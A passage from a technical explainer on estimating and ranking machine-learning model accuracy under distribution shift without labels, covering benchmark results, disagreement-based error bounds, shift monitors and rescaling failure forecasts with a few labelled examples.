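All these comparisons use rank correlation, and converting a forecast from one kind of error to another doesn't change the order. The comparisons therefore show which error to learn for a good ranking. But the conversion can distort the amounts substantially. Suppose an input's error is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, and the average over all inputs is 1. The logistic errors are 0.11 and 0.76, with a mean of 0.43. Converting 0.43 back gives an absolute error of 0.84, although the input's true average is 1. Squaring 0.84 gives 0.71, less than half the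 true average squared error of 1.64.

The bias arises because the logistic curve flattens, so large errors count for less in the average. The bias is greatest for inputs whose errors vary most. A developer who needs both a ranking and amounts could train on logistic error and then fit the conversion back to amounts on held-out data, instead of using the exact inverse of the logistic formula.

### Ranking whole datasets

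Many decisions concern a whole dataset, such as which of several cities a classifier will handle worst. Averaging the predicted errors over a city removes much of the noise in individual predictions, but none of the bias they share.

The accuracy estimate also depends on how the forecasts are combined. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being wrong on every input, and a failure predictor forecasts this exactly. Averaging the forecasts gives the correct accuracy, 80%. Counting only inputs with a forecast above 50% as errors gives an accuracy of 100%, because no forecast reaches that threshold.

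Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested rankings on two text collections. One has over 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, which the base model labels as offensive or not. The other has reviews from 15 categories of Amazon products, labelled positive, neutral or negative. They fitted a failure predictor to one city or category, estimated the base model's accuracy on the others, and compared the estimated order with the true one. Most of the failure predictors were large language models, which judged from a few examples whether the base model would be right. The table gives the average rank correlation:

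| Method | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa (a smaller language model) | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.314 | −0.139 |
| Linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| Text similarity, no error prediction | 0.042 | 0.302 |

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the spread of the true accuracies. Their standard deviation was 2.8 percentage points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories, so a small mistake in an estimate could change the order of the categories.

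We can check how much this explains. Suppose that each estimate equals the true accuracy plus an independent error with standard deviation s, and that the true accuracies have standard deviation d. The correlation between them is then:

d/√(d² + s²)

If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, Llama's correlations of 0.625 on cities and 0.392 on products both imply s = 3.5 points. The narrower spread is therefore enough to explain the whole drop in Llama's correlation.

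The difference in spread doesn't explain the other results. By the same formula, Gemma's correlation should have fallen from 0.635 to about 0.40, but it fell to zero. The linear model did better on products, where the spread was narrower. Text similarity, which uses no information about errors, beat four of the six failure predictors there. Several of the language models evidently judged reviews less well than tweets, even after allowing for the spread.

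Rammouz and colleagues also artificially widened the gaps between domains, starting with one where every answer was right and adding more errors to each successive domain. The rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. In one version they added errors only where the failure predictor had forecast a mistake, which necessarily makes its forecasts more accurate. That version supports their second condition, that forecasts must match the base model's actual errors, but it can't show how often real shifts meet that condition.

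### Ranking models on new data

A developer can also keep the dataset fixed and ask which of several models will do best on it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten ways of doing this without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Four methods did fairly well overall:

- **Confidence threshold (ATC)** finds the confidence level that gives the right accuracy on old data, then counts the new inputs above it.
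- **Neighbourhood invariance** measures how often the model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly.
- **Agreement** uses how often different models give the same answer.
- **Label transport (COTT)** compares the model's answers on new data with the mix of correct labels in the old data.

These are their rank correlations with true accuracy on seven of the datasets:

| Test data | ATC | Invariance | Agreement | COTT |
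|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-A, hard photographs | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| iWildCam, new wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert, ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

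Synthetic corruptions are again the easy case. The last three datasets each contain a single group that models tend to get wrong. Most blond people in CelebA's training data are women, so models often label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. These test sets also violate COTT's assumption that the mix of labels barely changes, because each contains only one class.

A correlation of −0.85 is strong, so reversing the order would give a good ranking. But a developer would need some labels to know to reverse it.

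Rank correlation also depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. In one test on photographs with new backgrounds, ATC had a rank correlation of 0.95 over all the models, but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. A developer choosing between the best few models needs this second, harder ranking.

### How far off are the amounts?

*ODP-Bench* scores only the order of the estimates, so it can't show whether an estimated accuracy of 80% is close to the truth. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, measured how close such estimates come to the truth on 11 image benchmarks. The simplest estimate was the model's average confidence. They first adjusted every method's confidences on old data, so the errors they measured remain after ordinary calibration.

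They also proposed a cautious alternative that gives an upper limit on the error. It trains a second classifier, the critic, on the features or logits of the base model. The critic has to agree with the base model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If a simple critic can do both, then the labels could plausibly differ from the base model's answers that much, too. The limit is:

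error on new data ≤ error on old data + (critic's disagreement on new data − its disagreement on old data) + sampling term

Suppose the base model is wrong on 10% of old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old inputs and 28% of new ones. Before the sampling term, the limit is 10 + (28 − 3) = 35%. With 5,000 inputs from each dataset, and allowing a 1% chance of unlucky samples, the sampling term adds about 5 points.

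The table compares the methods, leaving out networks whose training deliberately made old and new data look alike:

| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Estimates that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Label transport (COT) | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic, full limit | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC and COT, the version of label transport without a threshold, usually underestimated the error, and by more as the true error grew. Estimates that are off by 6.7 points on average may be good enough to tell whether a model is roughly 90% or 50% accurate. But product categories differ by only 1.5 points, so such estimates would rank them reliably only if they were off by about the same amount in every category.

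The critic's limit depends on the assumption that the true labels differ from the base model's answers no more than the critic does, which nobody can check without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the assumption would fail for the networks left out of the table, because their training removes the differences that the critic needs. For those networks, the limit held only 75% of the time.

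### Is the shift harmful?

A monitor for a deployed model has the simpler task of raising an alarm when accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable amount, and detecting any change in the inputs is a poor substitute for detecting that fall.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested monitors on 14 shifts, using two models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On one benign shift, in census income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but MMD, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, raised an alarm every time.

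Their own monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to keep giving correct answers on a labelled set of old data while contradicting its own earlier answers on the new batch. These aims conflict less when the new batch has shifted than when it is familiar, so the loss on the labelled set falls lower. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs on old data.

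Averaging their results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts gives:

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| MSP | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (uses the model's gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

CALD is better than MMD at ignoring benign shifts, but it is only modestly better than the simple softmax score with TabICL and no better with TabPFN. For this comparison, Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate using examples of the shifts, which a real user wouldn't have. They report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

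They also explain why a monitor of inputs can't track harm perfectly. Let M be the set of inputs the base model gets wrong. If the correct answers for each input stay the same, and the data change from distribution P to distribution Q, the change in the error rate is:

Q(M) − P(M)

A shift in the inputs changes the error rate only if it changes the share of inputs that fall in M. Suppose a depth network fails in dim rooms, and a new building has the same share of dim rooms but twice as many kitchens. An input monitor will detect the extra kitchens, even though the error rate hasn't changed. A good failure predictor could ignore them, because it in effect estimates M.

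*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied a different kind of harm, the loss of coverage. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and uses old data to choose how large the set must be to contain the correct answer, say, 90% of the time. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the correct answer, not the share of predictions a system accepts. On eight supply-chain tasks, with data from before, during and after the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points.

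MMD and two other shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, including the one that lost 0.1 points. Their signal strength had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, though with only eight tasks that correlation is very uncertain (approximate 95% interval −0.6 to 0.8). The alarms are firmer evidence, except those from the population stability index, which compares how often values fall into each of several ranges. Lee counted any index above 0.002 as a shift, while the conventional threshold is 0.1. The test sets also had at least 88,000 rows, enough for a statistical test to detect changes too small to matter.

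A model's reliance on its most important input feature was a better guide, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on the same eight tasks and 0.85 on 16 tasks from nine fields. This measure worked for models built by gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one after another, but much less well for random forests and neural networks. In the worst cases, the models became more confident as coverage collapsed, so the problem would not have been visible in their predicted probabilities.

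### What a monitor needs from a failure predictor

A monitor can use a failure predictor in place of labels, but ranking examples well within each batch isn't enough. The monitor compares new data with old, so its result can be wrong if the scale of the predicted errors changes between the two.

The simplest monitor tracks the average predicted error. Suppose the true and predicted errors both average 0.2 metres on clean photographs. On new photographs the true average doubles to 0.4 metres, but the predictions are only half the true error. The average prediction is still 0.2 metres, so the monitor detects no change, even if the predictor ranks the new photographs perfectly by error.

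Another design counts how many forecasts exceed a fixed threshold. Let r be the share of inputs the base model gets wrong, t the share of failures that the predictor flags, and u the share of right answers that it flags. The total share of flagged inputs is:

q = u + (t − u)r

If t and u stay the same, q rises whenever r does, and we can recover the failure rate as r = (q − u)/(t − u). The predicted errors can be inaccurate as amounts, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold as often as they did on the old labelled data.

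Suppose t = 70% and u = 10%. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 15%, the share of flagged inputs rises from 13% to 19%. But if the failure rate stays at 5% and u rises to 20% because the new photographs look odd, the share of flagged inputs reaches 22.5%. A ten-point rise in how often the predictor flags right answers can therefore increase the flagged share more than a tripling of the failure rate, because the model answers most inputs correctly.

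### Restoring the scale with a few labels

The right scale evidently differs from one shift to another, so it's safer to measure it on labelled data from the new setting than to learn it from earlier shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg tried the second approach with the accuracy estimates, fitting a scale factor or an offset on all their datasets but one. They wanted a chosen share of the estimates not to overstate accuracy. On the remaining dataset, the corrected estimates came fairly close to that share but missed it, and their average error was larger than the critic's.

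Suppose a predictor's forecasts are too low in a new building, and someone measures the correct depths for five randomly chosen photographs:

| Photograph | Forecast (metres) | Actual error (metres) | Forecast × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The actual errors add up to 3.0 metres and the forecasts to 1.5, so the scale factor is 3.0/1.5 = 2. If the average forecast for the rest of the building is 0.28 metres, the corrected estimate is 0.56 metres. The correction also fixes the earlier combined ranking, because shifted A's forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.6 metres, above clean B at 0.4.

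Five labels are enough here only because the errors follow the forecasts closely. If actual errors typically differ from the corrected forecasts by as much as the average error, the scale factor has a standard error of about 20% with 25 labels, 10% with 100 and 5% with 400.

IO-CUE forecasts squared errors, so its best scale factor is slightly different. Multiplying every forecast gᵢ by c and minimising the Gaussian loss on n labelled examples gives:

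c = (1/n) Σᵢ (squared errorᵢ/gᵢ)

An example with a very small predicted error and a large actual error can dominate this average, so it helps to check the individual ratios before using it.

For a classifier, multiplying the odds of failure instead of the forecast probabilities keeps every forecast below 1. Suppose the forecast failure rate is 5% for half the inputs and 15% for the other half, an average of 10%, but 40 of 200 labelled answers (20%) are wrong. Multiplying the odds by about 2.3 raises the forecasts to 11% and 29%, which average 20%. The observed failure rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 25%.

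Multiplying every forecast by the same factor doesn't change their order within the new data, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. The factor can also be wrong for some groups. If forecasts are half the true error on blurred photographs but correct on flipped ones, a factor of 1.5 is too low for the blurred photographs and too high for the flipped ones. The developer would need labels from both groups and a separate factor for each. The labelled photographs must also be a random sample of the new data, or of each group. If people label only those with the highest forecasts, the factor may be wrong for the rest.

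If the developer needs only the average error on the new data, forecasts with the wrong scale can still reduce the number of labels needed. The developer can fit a straight line from forecasts to errors on the labelled photographs, then apply it to the average forecast for all the photographs. If the forecasts and errors have an ordinary correlation of ρ, and there are many unlabelled photographs, using the forecasts multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, 75 labels give about the same precision as 100 labels without forecasts. With a correlation of 0.9, about 19 labels are enough, although a line fitted to so few points is uncertain.
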